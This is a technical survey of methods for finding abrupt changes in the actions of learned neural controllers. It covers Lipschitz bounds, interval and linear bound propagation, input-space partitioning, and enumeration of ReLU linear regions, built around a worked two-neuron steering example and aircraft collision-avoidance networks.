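# Detecting abrupt changes in the actions of learned neural controllers by partitioning the input space

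## What counts as an abrupt change in a learned controller

A learned neural controller is a neural network that maps the observed state of a physical system to an action, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. Training adjusts the network's weights until its actions score well on some objective. The resulting controller may behave sensibly almost everywhere yet change its action sharply between two nearly identical states. One way to look for these abrupt changes is to divide the input space into regions, work out which actions the controller takes in each, and compare neighboring regions. There is no single standard method for doing this, and the techniques come from network verification, the study of the linear pieces of neural networks, discontinuity detection and the analysis of dynamical systems.

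Sharp changes matter because hardware has to carry them out. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, attribute the rapid oscillation typical of controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) to over-sensitivity, meaning that a minor disturbance in the state produces a large deviation in the action. The oscillation wears out components and in severe cases endangers people. But a sharp change is not always a fault. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) points out that the best policy for swinging a pendulum upright is non-smooth.

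### A controller small enough to check by hand

*Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (Böttcher, 2025) distinguishes open-loop controllers, whose actions depend only on the time step, from closed-loop controllers, whose actions depend on the current state. Only closed-loop controllers matter here because only they can react abruptly to a state.

Many such controllers are ReLU networks. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network alternates this operation with affine maps, which are weighted sums plus a constant. The following one has a single input and two ReLUs:

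u(p) = −0.5 + ReLU(50p + 0.5) − ReLU(50p − 0.5)

Here p is a car's lateral position in metres, from −2 to 2, with positive to the left of the road's centre. The output u is the steering angle in radians, also positive to the left, and an obstacle stands in the middle of the road ahead. For p below −0.01, both ReLUs output zero and the car steers 0.5 rad (about 29 degrees) to the right. At p = −0.01 the first ReLU becomes active and the angle rises at 50 radians per metre. At p = 0.01 the second becomes active and cancels further growth, so the angle stays at 0.5 rad. The steering therefore reverses from right to left over a two-centimetre change in lateral position.

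*Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of this shape. It plots the best steering angle for a vehicle approaching an obstacle against the vehicle's lateral position. The best angle changes sign abruptly at the centre of the road. An ordinary network policy changes its angle continuously there, and at the centre it steers straight ahead. The weights above are round numbers and were not learned by training.

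### Continuity and the Lipschitz constant

A function is continuous at a point if, for any tolerance, the output changes by less than that tolerance for all inputs close enough to the point. Lipschitz continuity is a stronger condition, which requires one constant K such that the actions at any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs. The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant. For u(p) it is 50 radians per metre, which is set by the region where the function is steepest. Between p = 0.02 and p = 2 the constant is zero. Because the constant can vary this much between regions, Kwak and Hwang distinguish a global constant from local ones and warn that a single global limit cannot suit every region.

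The output of an ordinary ReLU network cannot jump, because affine maps and ReLU are continuous and a composition of continuous functions is continuous. *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (Huybrechs, 2025) builds networks by hand as if they were programs, and explains that a ReLU network can reproduce an if-then-else statement only when the two branches agree at the threshold. The branches of the rule "steer 0.5 if p ≥ 0, otherwise −0.5" differ by 1 radian at p = 0, so no ReLU network of any size computes it.

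The same layer-by-layer reasoning gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. If every activation and every weight matrix has a finite Lipschitz constant, the bound is the product of those constants, as *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) sets out for policy networks. *Learning Neural Observer-Predictor Models for Limb-level Sampling-based Locomotion Planning* (2025) uses the version for ReLU networks, which multiplies the spectral norms of the weight matrices. A spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. In the steering example, the norms are 50√2 and √2, so the bound is 100, twice the true value. The bound would be exact only if both layers could stretch the same change in input by their largest factors, which they can't here. The same bound holds for tanh networks because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1. A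 finite Lipschitz constant rules out an instantaneous change, but the constant may still be enormous.

### Jumps, ramps and kinks

The word "discontinuity" gets used for three different things, and a check that confuses them will report the wrong fault.

At a true discontinuity, the action jumps between inputs on either side, however close together they are. Zou and colleagues define it by limits, with the action tending to two different values as the input approaches the critical point from two sides. Since the network itself cannot produce such a jump, it must come from an operation attached to the network, most often one that selects the action with the best score. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose early neural version became a common test case for verification, works this way. Its networks have five outputs, one for each possible turn advisory, and the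 system issues the advisory with the lowest output, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). The outputs vary continuously with the aircraft's state, but the advisory changes abruptly when a different output becomes the lowest. In *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021) prove that a continuous deterministic policy with discrete actions on a connected state space must be constant, so any deterministic controller that chooses among discrete actions on such a space, and doesn't always choose the same one, has a true discontinuity somewhere.

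Switching between networks can also cause abrupt changes. ACAS Xu has 45 networks, and *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes how the system chooses among them according to the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Nothing in this arrangement forces the outputs of two networks to match at a switch. One explicit aim of *BAPR* (2026), a method for robots whose actuators change behaviour mid-task, is to avoid the discontinuities caused by switching among separately trained policies.

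The switch can also be inside a single model. In a sparse mixture-of-experts network, a gate scores several sub-networks, keeps the k highest-scoring ones and blends only their outputs. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a gate divides the input space into cells. The output is smooth inside a cell and can jump where the k-th score ties with the next one. The tie surfaces have no volume, so a random sample will essentially never land on one, but their neighbourhoods do have volume. Within a large ball of radius R, the share of the volume within ε of a two-way tie shrinks like ε/R, and the share near a three-way tie shrinks like (ε/R)². A random walk leaves its cell through a two-way tie with probability one. The experiments use language and vision models, but the geometry applies to any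 controller with the same kind of gate, and it suggests searching the two-way ties first. The policy that Zou and colleagues propose uses a similar selection step. Its network outputs several candidate steering angles with a probability for each, and the car takes the most probable.

A steep ramp is a continuous but very fast change, as with the two centimetres in the steering example. Softening a hard choice turns a jump into a ramp, usually with softmax, which converts scores into positive weights that sum to one. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the weights change by at most half the change in the scores. Multiplying the scores by a sharpness λ raises this limit to λ/2. In a test on a pole-balancing task with λ = 4, the largest measured ratio of weight change to score change was 1.9996, against a limit of 2. Greater sharpness therefore makes the ramp steeper but keeps it continuous,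 provided the controller acts on the weights themselves. If the controller instead picks the action with the largest weight, its output can still jump. *ReMoE* (2024) removes the jump in a mixture-of-experts gate by moving the cut-off to zero, so that a sub-network's weight is already zero when it drops out.

Ramps also appear when the ideal action is discontinuous. Optimal rules often switch between extremes at a threshold, and for such targets *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk--Reward Optimization* (2026) rejects the usual measure of approximation error, which is the largest error over all inputs. The steering example shows why. Any continuous curve from −0.5 to 0.5 passes through 0, where it is half a radian from both correct answers. Further training can narrow the band of bad inputs without reducing the error in the middle.

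At a kink, the action is continuous but its slope, the gain, jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes each ReLU in one dimension as contributing a hinge. The steering network has two, and its gain goes from 0 to 50 at p = −0.01 and back to 0 at p = 0.01. A kink alone is usually harmless, as in ReLU(0.1p), where the gain changes by only 0.1. But kinks mark the edges of ramps and the borders of linear regions, the pieces of input space on which a ReLU network is a single affine function. *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Function Spaces* (2026) shows that when the middle one of three such pieces narrows to a point, the two gain jumps add. In the steering example the jumps are +50 and −50, so a ramp that narrows at fixed gain disappears. For the ramp to keep its one-radian rise as its width w shrinks, the gain has to grow as 1/w. A tanh network has no kinks because tanh is smooth,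 so its ramps have rounded corners.

### The δ and J criterion

As a working definition, a controller has an abrupt change if two inputs at most a distance δ apart produce actions that differ by more than J, for chosen thresholds δ and J.

The definition deliberately covers both tall jumps and steep ramps, because a position sensor with an error of a few centimetres may report a value on either side of either one. Verification researchers already study the opposite property, global robustness. In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) call an output (δ, ε)-globally robust if any two inputs that differ by at most δ in every coordinate give outputs that differ by at most ε. A controller with one output therefore has an abrupt change exactly when that output is not (δ, J)-globally robust. They also ask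 how small ε can be for a given δ. For the steering network, the smallest ε is 50δ until δ reaches 0.02 m, and 1 rad from there on.

The example uses δ = 0.05 m and J = 0.8 rad. The positions −0.02 and 0.03 are 0.05 m apart and their actions differ by 1 rad, so the controller has an abrupt change. Other choices give other verdicts on the same network:

| δ (m) | Largest change in action (rad) | Abrupt at J = 0.4? | Abrupt at J = 0.8? |
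|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.25 | no | no |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| 0.018 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | yes | yes |

At J = 0.8 the ramp passes whenever δ is 0.016 m or less, whereas a true jump of one radian would fail at every δ, however small. Too large a δ makes the test useless because even gentle controllers fail. For example, u = 0.25p goes from −0.5 to 0.5 over the full four metres, and it fails if δ is 4 m.

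If the controller's Lipschitz constant is at most J/δ, there is no abrupt change. Here J/δ is 16 radians per metre and the constant is 50, so an abrupt change is possible but not certain. A ramp with a gain of 50 could be just two millimetres wide, and would then change the action by 0.1 rad, which is too little to count as abrupt.

Both δ and J should come from the physical system. δ can be based on sensor error or on the distance the state travels between two control steps. For example, a car drifting sideways at half a metre per second, under a controller that runs ten times a second, moves 0.05 m between steps. J is the smallest change in action that would matter for the actuators or the passengers.

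### Inputs in different units

When a controller's inputs have different units, "at most δ apart" means something different for each one. Bak and Tran list the inputs of ACAS Xu, which include a distance of up to 60,760 feet, two angles between −π and π radians, and two speeds of up to 1,200 feet per second. Applied to the raw numbers, δ = 0.05 means about half an inch of distance but nearly three degrees of angle. This can be fixed by setting a separate tolerance for each input or, equivalently, by dividing each input by its tolerance and setting δ to 1. Dividing each input by its range instead would treat 608 feet and 3.6 degrees as equal changes, because each is one per cent of its range, and there is no reason to think they matter equally.

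Le Lan and colleagues point out that continuity depends on how one measures distance between states. A change of units can easily reverse a δ and J verdict, although it cannot create or remove a true discontinuity. Suppose the steering network receives p in centimetres, so that its gain becomes 0.5 radians per centimetre. A tester who leaves δ at 0.05 is now comparing positions half a millimetre apart, finds a largest change of 0.025 rad, and passes the controller. Headings just either side of π are almost the same direction, but their raw values differ by nearly 2π, so the check will never compare them unless the distance wraps around.

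Whether a change in action counts as abrupt also depends on the threshold J. The ACAS Xu advisories correspond to turn rates from 3 degrees per second left to 3 right, in steps of 1.5. With J = 2 degrees per second, a switch from a strong left turn (3 degrees per second) to no turn counts as abrupt, but a switch from a weak left turn (1.5 degrees per second) to no turn does not, though both are true discontinuities. In *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, He and Nakamura (2026) object that a single Lipschitz limit has no clear physical meaning for humanoid robots. They derive direction-dependent limits on the gain matrix from the stiffness that the task allows.

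### The steps of a partition check

Once δ, J and the scaling are fixed, a partition check divides the input space into cells that cover it and overlap only at their boundaries. For each cell, the check either computes an enclosure, which is an interval or set guaranteed to contain every action the controller takes there, or runs the controller on sample inputs and records its actions. It then looks for actions more than J apart, both between neighbouring cells and within any cell wide enough to contain an abrupt change. A loose enclosure can indicate a change that isn't there, so each finding must be confirmed with two actual inputs at most δ apart whose actions differ by more than J. Sparse samples can also miss a change. The last step is to assess the consequences in closed loop, with the controller acting on the physical system, by determining whether the system ever reaches those states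 and what happens to it when it does.

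## Dividing the input space into boxes and bounding the action in each

The simplest cells are boxes. A box has one interval for each input, so it is a segment when the controller has one input and a rectangle when it has two. A check with boxes goes through these steps:

1. Cover the domain with a single box or a coarse grid.
2. Compute an enclosure of the action for each box.
3. Accept a box if its enclosure is narrow enough. Otherwise cut the box in two and return both halves to the list.
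4. Stop when the list is empty, when the remaining boxes reach a minimum width, or when the time runs out.

Verification researchers call this branch-and-bound. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier runs it on a graphics processor, which can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once. If the budget runs out while boxes remain unresolved, the result is inconclusive and does not count as a pass.

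A sensible tolerance for the width of an enclosure is J, because a box whose enclosure is no wider than J cannot contain an abrupt change. Changes that straddle the edge between two boxes need a separate comparison of neighbours. The minimum box width stops the splitting at true discontinuities. If the action jumps by one radian inside a box, every enclosure for that box is at least one radian wide, and splitting the box usually leaves the jump inside one of the halves.

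### Interval propagation

The fastest way to get an enclosure is to pass intervals through the network one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. An affine layer with weight matrix W and constants b turns the centre into Wμ + b and the radius into |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the two ends of the output interval. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

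For the steering network, the box of positions from 0.5 to 0.55 m has a centre of 0.525 and a radius of 0.025. After the first affine layer the centres are 26.75 and 25.75, both with radius 1.25, so the two ReLUs receive the intervals [25.5, 28] and [24.5, 27]. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The output layer subtracts the second from the first and subtracts a further 0.5, which gives a centre of 0.5 and a radius of 2.5. The enclosure is therefore [−2, 3], although the true action is 0.5 everywhere in the box.

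The action cannot reach the upper end, 3, because the first ReLU outputs 28 only at p = 0.55 and the second outputs 24.5 only at p = 0.5. Interval arithmetic includes 3 because it treats the two ReLUs as independent even though they share an input. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) call this the dependency problem in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*.

The enclosure narrows only in proportion to the box. For a box of width h to the right of the ramp, each ReLU outputs an interval of width 50h, and the subtraction adds the two widths, so the enclosure is 100h wide. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule that the enclosure's width is at most the box's width times the same kind of product of norms that bounds the Lipschitz constant. For boxes, the norm is the largest sum of absolute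 weights in any row, which gives 50 × 2 = 100 here. To narrow the enclosure to J = 0.8 rad, the boxes have to be 8 mm wide, even though the steering angle is constant on this stretch of road.

Interval bounds are tight in some regions. To the left of the ramp, both ReLUs output zero and the enclosure is exactly −0.5. Tightness also depends on training. Gowal and colleagues found that the bounds can be quite weak for ordinary networks, but become tight when the interval bound is included in the loss function during training. Their networks were image classifiers, and this method doesn't help someone who has to check a controller that is already trained.

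### Linear bounds

Linear bounds avoid most of this looseness by expressing each intermediate quantity as a formula in the inputs. A ReLU is active on a box if the number entering it is never negative there, and inactive if it is never positive. Between 0.5 and 0.55 m both ReLUs are active, so the action is −0.5 + (50p + 0.5) − (50p − 0.5). The terms in p cancel, so the enclosure shrinks to the single value 0.5.

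Wang and colleagues show the same effect on a small network that steers a drone. Its inputs are the distance x to an intruder, from 4 to 6, and the angle of approach y, from 1 to 5. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output, the steering angle, is their difference. Plain intervals give an output between 0 and 22, too wide to prove that the angle stays below 20. Simplifying the difference to x + 2y before computing the bounds gives a range of 6 to 16. In the evaluation of their verifier, ReluVal, such formulas reduced the error of the output bounds by 85.67 per cent compared with plain intervals.

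A ReLU is ambiguous if it is active in one part of the box and inactive in another. No single line matches an ambiguous ReLU across the whole box, so the usual approach is to bound it between two lines. If the ReLU's input z ranges from a to b, with a < 0 < b, then ReLU(z) is at least αz for any slope α between 0 and 1, and at most b(z − a)/(b − a), the line joining the two ends of its graph.

The method that Li and colleagues describe starts from the output and works backwards:

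1. Write the action as a weighted sum of the ReLUs in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each ReLU with one of its lines. For an upper bound on the action, use the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative. For a lower bound, do the opposite.
3. Substitute the affine layer underneath, which turns the expression into a weighted sum of the previous layer's ReLUs, and repeat until only the inputs remain.
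4. Evaluate the result at the corner of the box where it is most extreme. The signs of the weights determine which corner that is.

Step 2 requires the range from a to b for every ReLU. The verifier can find these ranges by running the same procedure, treating each neuron in turn as the output. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

For positions from 0 to 0.05 m, the first ReLU is active and the second is ambiguous, with z running from −0.5 to 2. The upper line for the second ReLU is 40p. The action is 50p minus the second ReLU, so its lower bound is 50p − 40p = 10p, which is never below 0. The upper bound depends on the slope α. With α = 1 it is 50p − (50p − 0.5) = 0.5, which is exact, but with α = 0 it is 50p, which reaches 2.5. Every slope gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the best one. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) note in *Closing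 the Loop* that gradient methods can do this search while keeping the calculation fast on a graphics processor.

The next table compares both kinds of enclosure on four boxes, all 5 cm wide.

| Box (m) | Intervals (rad) | Linear bounds, best slopes (rad) | True range (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.55 to −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.02 to 0.03 | −1.5 to 1.5 | −0.7 to 0.7 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.05 | −2 to 2.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
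| 0.5 to 0.55 | −2 to 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The box from −0.02 to 0.03 m contains the whole ramp, and both ReLUs are ambiguous in it. Linear bounds overestimate there, even with the best slopes.

Over the whole road, linear bounds require far fewer boxes and calculations than intervals. Suppose the check starts with one box from −2 to 2 m, cuts boxes at their midpoints and accepts any enclosure no wider than 0.8 rad. With intervals, it ends with 257 boxes, 256 of them on the right-hand side, after 513 enclosure calculations. With linear bounds, it ends after three calculations with two boxes, −2 to 0 and 0 to 2, whose enclosures are [−0.5, 0] and [0, 0.5]. The ramp lies across their shared edge, so neither box contains a change of more than 0.8 rad, and this partition is useful only if neighbouring boxes are also compared.

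Everett, Habibi and How (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, separate the choice of bounding method from the choice of splitting method. A "propagator" computes the enclosure for one box, and a "partitioner" decides which boxes to use. They tested combinations on random networks, allowing each up to 100 enclosure calculations and measuring the error of the resulting output box (zero is exact). For networks with two inputs and 100 hidden neurons, the average error was 77.7 with intervals and no splitting, 4.06 with intervals and splitting, 3.29 with linear bounds alone, and 0.012 with linear bounds and splitting. Combining the two improvements therefore reduced the error far more than either did alone. In much deeper networks, intervals had an error in the hundreds of millions even with splitting, while linear bounds with splitting stayed around 0.1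 to 0.2. With a limit of about 100 calculations, no way of splitting makes up for poor bounds in a deep network.

### Choosing where to split

A uniform grid is the easiest partition to build, but it can use far more boxes than necessary. Xiang and colleagues compared one with their simulation-guided method on a network that predicts the tip position of a two-jointed robot arm from its joint angles. The uniform grid took 16,384 boxes and 4.43 seconds to bound the set of positions, while the simulation-guided method found the same bounds with 397 boxes in 0.14 seconds.

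The simulation-guided method first runs the network on random inputs (1,000 in this test) and records the range of the outputs. A box whose enclosure lies inside that range cannot extend it, so the method leaves the box alone. It bisects all the others until they reach the minimum width. Everett and colleagues instead always split the box whose enclosure extends furthest beyond the sampled range. On the same arm, with two seconds of computing time, their best combination of this greedy rule with linear bounds had 96 per cent less error than the original method, which used intervals. The greedy rule with intervals had 80 per cent less. With linear bounds on the small random networks, however, the original order had about a quarter of the greedy rule's error for the output box.

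These gains don't carry over directly to a search for abrupt changes, because both rules are designed to find the overall range of the output. In the steering example, the samples would range from −0.5 to 0.5. After one cut, the enclosures of both halves of the road lie inside that range, so a simulation-guided method with linear bounds would stop without locating the ramp. A tester who borrows the idea should instead split a box according to the spread of actions inside it.

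Li and colleagues describe two common rules for choosing which input to cut when a box needs dividing. One cuts the longest side of the box. The other multiplies the length of each side by the size of that input's weight in the linear bound, and cuts the side with the largest product. They usually prefer the second, though it does not guarantee an improvement. It also helps when inputs have different units, since every product is in units of the action. On the raw inputs of ACAS Xu, the longest-side rule would halve the range of distances fourteen times before it first cut an angle.

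ReluVal also uses gradients, cutting the input with the most influence on the output. If the output only rises or only falls along an input, ReluVal evaluates the two ends of that input's interval instead of splitting it. In the steering network, the gain between 0 and 0.05 m is 50 minus something between 0 and 50, so it cannot be negative, and the actions at the two ends give the exact range. On ACAS Xu and a digit-recognition network, Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier verifier based on a logical solver. That figure covers the whole system, including symbolic bounds and parallel computing, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient rule. For closed-loop analysis, *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) uses the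 estimated rate at which sets of states contract to decide when and where to cut.

All these rules cut boxes parallel to the axes, usually in the middle. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) instead places the cut so that an ambiguous neuron becomes linear. In the steering network, that means cutting at p = −0.01 and p = 0.01, which makes linear bounds exact on all three pieces. Repeatedly halving the road never puts a cut at either point.

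With more inputs, the surface on which a neuron switches is generally tilted, so cutting along it produces pieces that are not boxes. Hjort and Rezine illustrate this with a network that computes the larger of two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 as ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x). The output never exceeds 1, but linear bounds on the whole square allow 1.5. Halving the range of x ten times towards x = 1 lowers the bound to about 1.001 on the remaining strip, and further halving never brings it to 1. A single cut along the line y = x gives a bound of 1 on both sides. When the neuron's upper and lower bounds are different formulas, as they often are in deeper layers, the cut can leave a third piece where the bounds don't determine whether the neuron is active.

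They compared their tool, DCut, with ReluVal on ACAS Xu, where each test instance pairs a network with a property to prove. DCut examined fewer pieces in 93.53 per cent of the instances. In one instance, it proved the property with 64 pieces, while ReluVal used 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.58 per cent, because it has to run a linear-programming solver to place its cuts and bound the pieces. On networks this small, bounding many boxes takes less time than bounding a few polytopes. In an abrupt-change check, there is also usually some gap between the true change and J, so the check rarely needs the exactness that made the diagonal cut necessary.

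Other verifiers leave the input boxes whole and split on neurons, treating "active" and "inactive" as separate cases. According to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), they do so because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Akinwande and colleagues caution that such a split may not tighten linear bounds by itself, since the bounds treat each neuron independently. The verifier also has to include the new condition in the calculation. Splitting on neurons is also less convenient for finding abrupt changes, because conditions on neurons don't directly give the range of positions or speeds where the changes occur.

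*BernBRS* (2026), a method for networks with polynomial activations, compares splits along inputs with splits on neurons at each step and makes the one that should improve the bound most. It can also restrict several neurons in one split, which produces at most 2p + 1 new pieces for p neurons, while splitting on each neuron separately could produce 3ᵖ. The method stops when no pieces remain or when it has used up a fixed budget of pieces. Because it works on the largest pieces first, whatever remains unresolved at the end is a small share of the input space.

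### Controllers that choose among discrete actions

If a controller picks from a short list of actions, the enclosure for a cell is the set of actions it can choose there. A cell with only one possible action contains no jump, and if the set is exact, a cell with two or more contains a boundary between actions.

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, partition the input space with a method they call adaptive verification. Their algorithm starts with one cell covering the whole input space and uses a verification tool to find which actions are possible in it. If more than one action is possible and the cell is above a minimum size, the algorithm splits the cell and repeats the check on each part. Large cells remain where the controller always takes the same action, and the smallest cells lie along the boundaries between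 actions.

With one input and one boundary, only one cell at each level is mixed (unless the boundary falls exactly on a cell edge). Halving the mixed cell 12 times, starting from a four-metre range, leaves 13 cells, with the mixed one about a millimetre wide. A uniform grid with cells that small has 4,096. With two inputs, the boundary is a curve, and halving the cell width roughly doubles the number of mixed cells.

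Calls to the verification tool take most of the time, so Katz and colleagues use an "informed" strategy to avoid some of them. It first runs the network at the corners of a cell. If two corners give different actions, the cell is mixed, and the algorithm can split it without calling the tool. The algorithm can also use the corners to choose which inputs to split, leaving whole any input along which the action never changes from corner to corner. If all corners give the same action, the tool still has to run, because the action may differ elsewhere in the cell.

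The tests used VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely modelled on an aircraft collision-avoidance system in the same family as ACAS Xu. VerticalCAS issues one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Each network has four inputs: the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, and the time until they lose lateral separation. The verification tool was ReluVal. In a reduced version of the problem, the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second.

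| Splitting strategy | Reduced problem (s) | Full problem (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid of smallest cells | 235.5 | 16,000 (estimated) |
| Split every input at once | 21.9 | 2,500.3 |
| Informed by the corners | 5.5 | 655.6 |

The informed strategy was about 43 times faster than the uniform grid on the reduced problem and about 24 times faster on the full one. The speedup depends on the controller having large regions with a single action. In the worst case, every cell splits down to the minimum size. The number of corners is also a problem, because a cell with n inputs has 2ⁿ of them. For controllers with many inputs, Katz and colleagues suggest ReluVal's gradient rule instead. The tester can stop the algorithm at any time and still have a valid partition, but with thicker boundaries.

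Few cells were mixed in an earlier study, Julian and Kochenderfer's *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019), which examined a controller for the mountain car. In this standard test problem, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The controller has two inputs, position and velocity, and three actions: push left, push right or do nothing. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the input space into 341,523 cells and used three methods to list the possible actions in each.

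ReluVal found a total of 344,127 actions across all the cells in 73 seconds. Every cell has at least one action, so at most 2,604 cells, or 0.8 per cent, can be mixed. Taking 100 random samples in each cell took 173 seconds and missed one action in one cell. Reluplex took nearly 16 hours and reported three actions that don't occur in their cells, because its numerical tolerance let in points just outside the cells. In the same study, a version of VerticalCAS with three inputs to each network needed 3.65 million cells and 175 hours of processor time with Reluplex.

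Both studies are several years old and ran their tools on ordinary processors, so their times are more useful for comparing splitting strategies than for estimating how long a current verifier would take. The mountain-car count also overstates the work needed to find action boundaries, because Julian and Kochenderfer wanted to prove that the car always reaches the goal and split any cell from which the car could land in the same cell one step later. The smallest cells are therefore at low speeds, at the bottom of the valley and on a steep stretch of the hill, whether or not the action changes there.

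## Using the linear regions of a ReLU network as the partition

Boxes rarely line up with the places where a network's gain changes, so the bounds computed on them are often loose. The linear regions of a ReLU network line up with these places exactly. On each region, the action is an affine function of the input, so a tester can calculate the exact range of actions instead of bounding it. The method requires access to the weights and doesn't work on networks with tanh activations, because they aren't piecewise linear.

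### From on/off patterns to polytopes

The activation pattern for a given input is a string of digits, with 1 for each ReLU that is active and 0 for each one that is not. In *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, Vincent and Schwager (2022) use this pattern to calculate the affine map and the region where it applies.

For a fixed pattern, each ReLU simply multiplies its input by 1 or 0. Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, and constants b₁, b₂ and b₃. Let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices with the patterns of the two hidden layers on their diagonals. The first hidden layer outputs h₁ = D₁(W₁x + b₁), the second outputs h₂ = D₂(W₂h₁ + b₂), and the action is W₃h₂ + b₃. Multiplying out gives

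u = Cx + d, where C = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and d = W₃D₂(W₂D₁b₁ + b₂) + b₃.

The matrix C is the gain, and each of its rows is the gradient of one output.

The same multiplication expresses the number entering each neuron as an affine function of x. That number is positive if the neuron is on and zero or negative if it is off, so each neuron contributes one linear inequality. The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a polytope. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, write out the six inequalities for a network with three inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each.

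In the steering network, suppose that the first ReLU is on and the second is off. The action is then −0.5 + (50p + 0.5) = 50p. The inequalities are 50p + 0.5 > 0 and 50p − 0.5 ≤ 0, so p lies between −0.01 and 0.01. The other patterns work the same way:

| Pattern | Positions (m) | Action (rad) | Gain (rad/m) | Change across the region (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | −2 to −0.01 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
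| 10 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 50p | 50 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.01 to 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth pattern, 01, is impossible because p would have to be both below −0.01 and above 0.01. Sattelberg and colleagues give an example of a network with two ReLUs that also has three regions and one impossible pattern.

Because the network is continuous, the actions agree at both shared boundaries, where 50p is −0.5 at p = −0.01 and 0.5 at p = 0.01. A tester who compares only the actions on either side of a boundary will therefore never find a difference, however steep the ramp. The tester has to compare actions at inputs up to δ apart.

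In a network with more than one input, each first-layer neuron switches between active and inactive at a hyperplane (a line if there are two inputs). Neurons in later layers switch at what Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, call bent hyperplanes. A bent hyperplane is flat inside each region formed by the earlier layers and changes direction where it crosses into another. It can cross itself or consist of several separate pieces.

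### Listing the regions

A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ conceivable patterns, most of which are usually impossible. Vincent and Schwager's algorithm avoids the impossible ones by moving from each region to its neighbours. It uses linear programming, which finds the largest value of a linear expression under a set of linear inequalities.

1. Run the network on any input and record the activation pattern.
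2. Write down the inequalities for that pattern, together with the limits of the domain.
3. Find which inequalities form the region's facets, meaning its flat outer faces. To test an inequality, remove it and use linear programming to see whether the remaining ones allow any input beyond its limit. If they don't, the inequality is redundant and forms no facet.
4. At each facet, flip the neuron that switches there to get the pattern of the region on the other side.
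5. Add any new patterns to the list, and repeat from step 2 until no unprocessed patterns remain.

In the steering example, the algorithm starts at p = 0.5, where both ReLUs are on. This requires p > −0.01 and p > 0.01. Removing the limit at 0.01 would let p fall as far as −0.01, so that limit is a facet. The limit at −0.01 is redundant because p must already exceed 0.01. Flipping the second ReLU leads to the ramp, where both limits are facets. Flipping the first ReLU from there leads to the left-hand region, and the algorithm stops with three regions.

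The list is complete because a chain of neighbours connects any two regions. In the worst case, step 3 needs one linear program for each neuron in every region. Vincent and Schwager found that a quick check with bounding boxes can first remove up to 90 per cent of the redundant inequalities. Their largest example still took 44 hours. This single network modelled the camera view, controller and motion of an aircraft taxiing on a runway, and it had 93,298 regions although its only inputs were sideways position and heading.

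A tester can stop the algorithm early and still use the partial list of regions it has found. A tester interested only in normal operation can also limit the search to the relevant inputs, and *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* notes that many applications need only a small bounded area. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes using this kind of marching to find the regions that a system can reach in practice.

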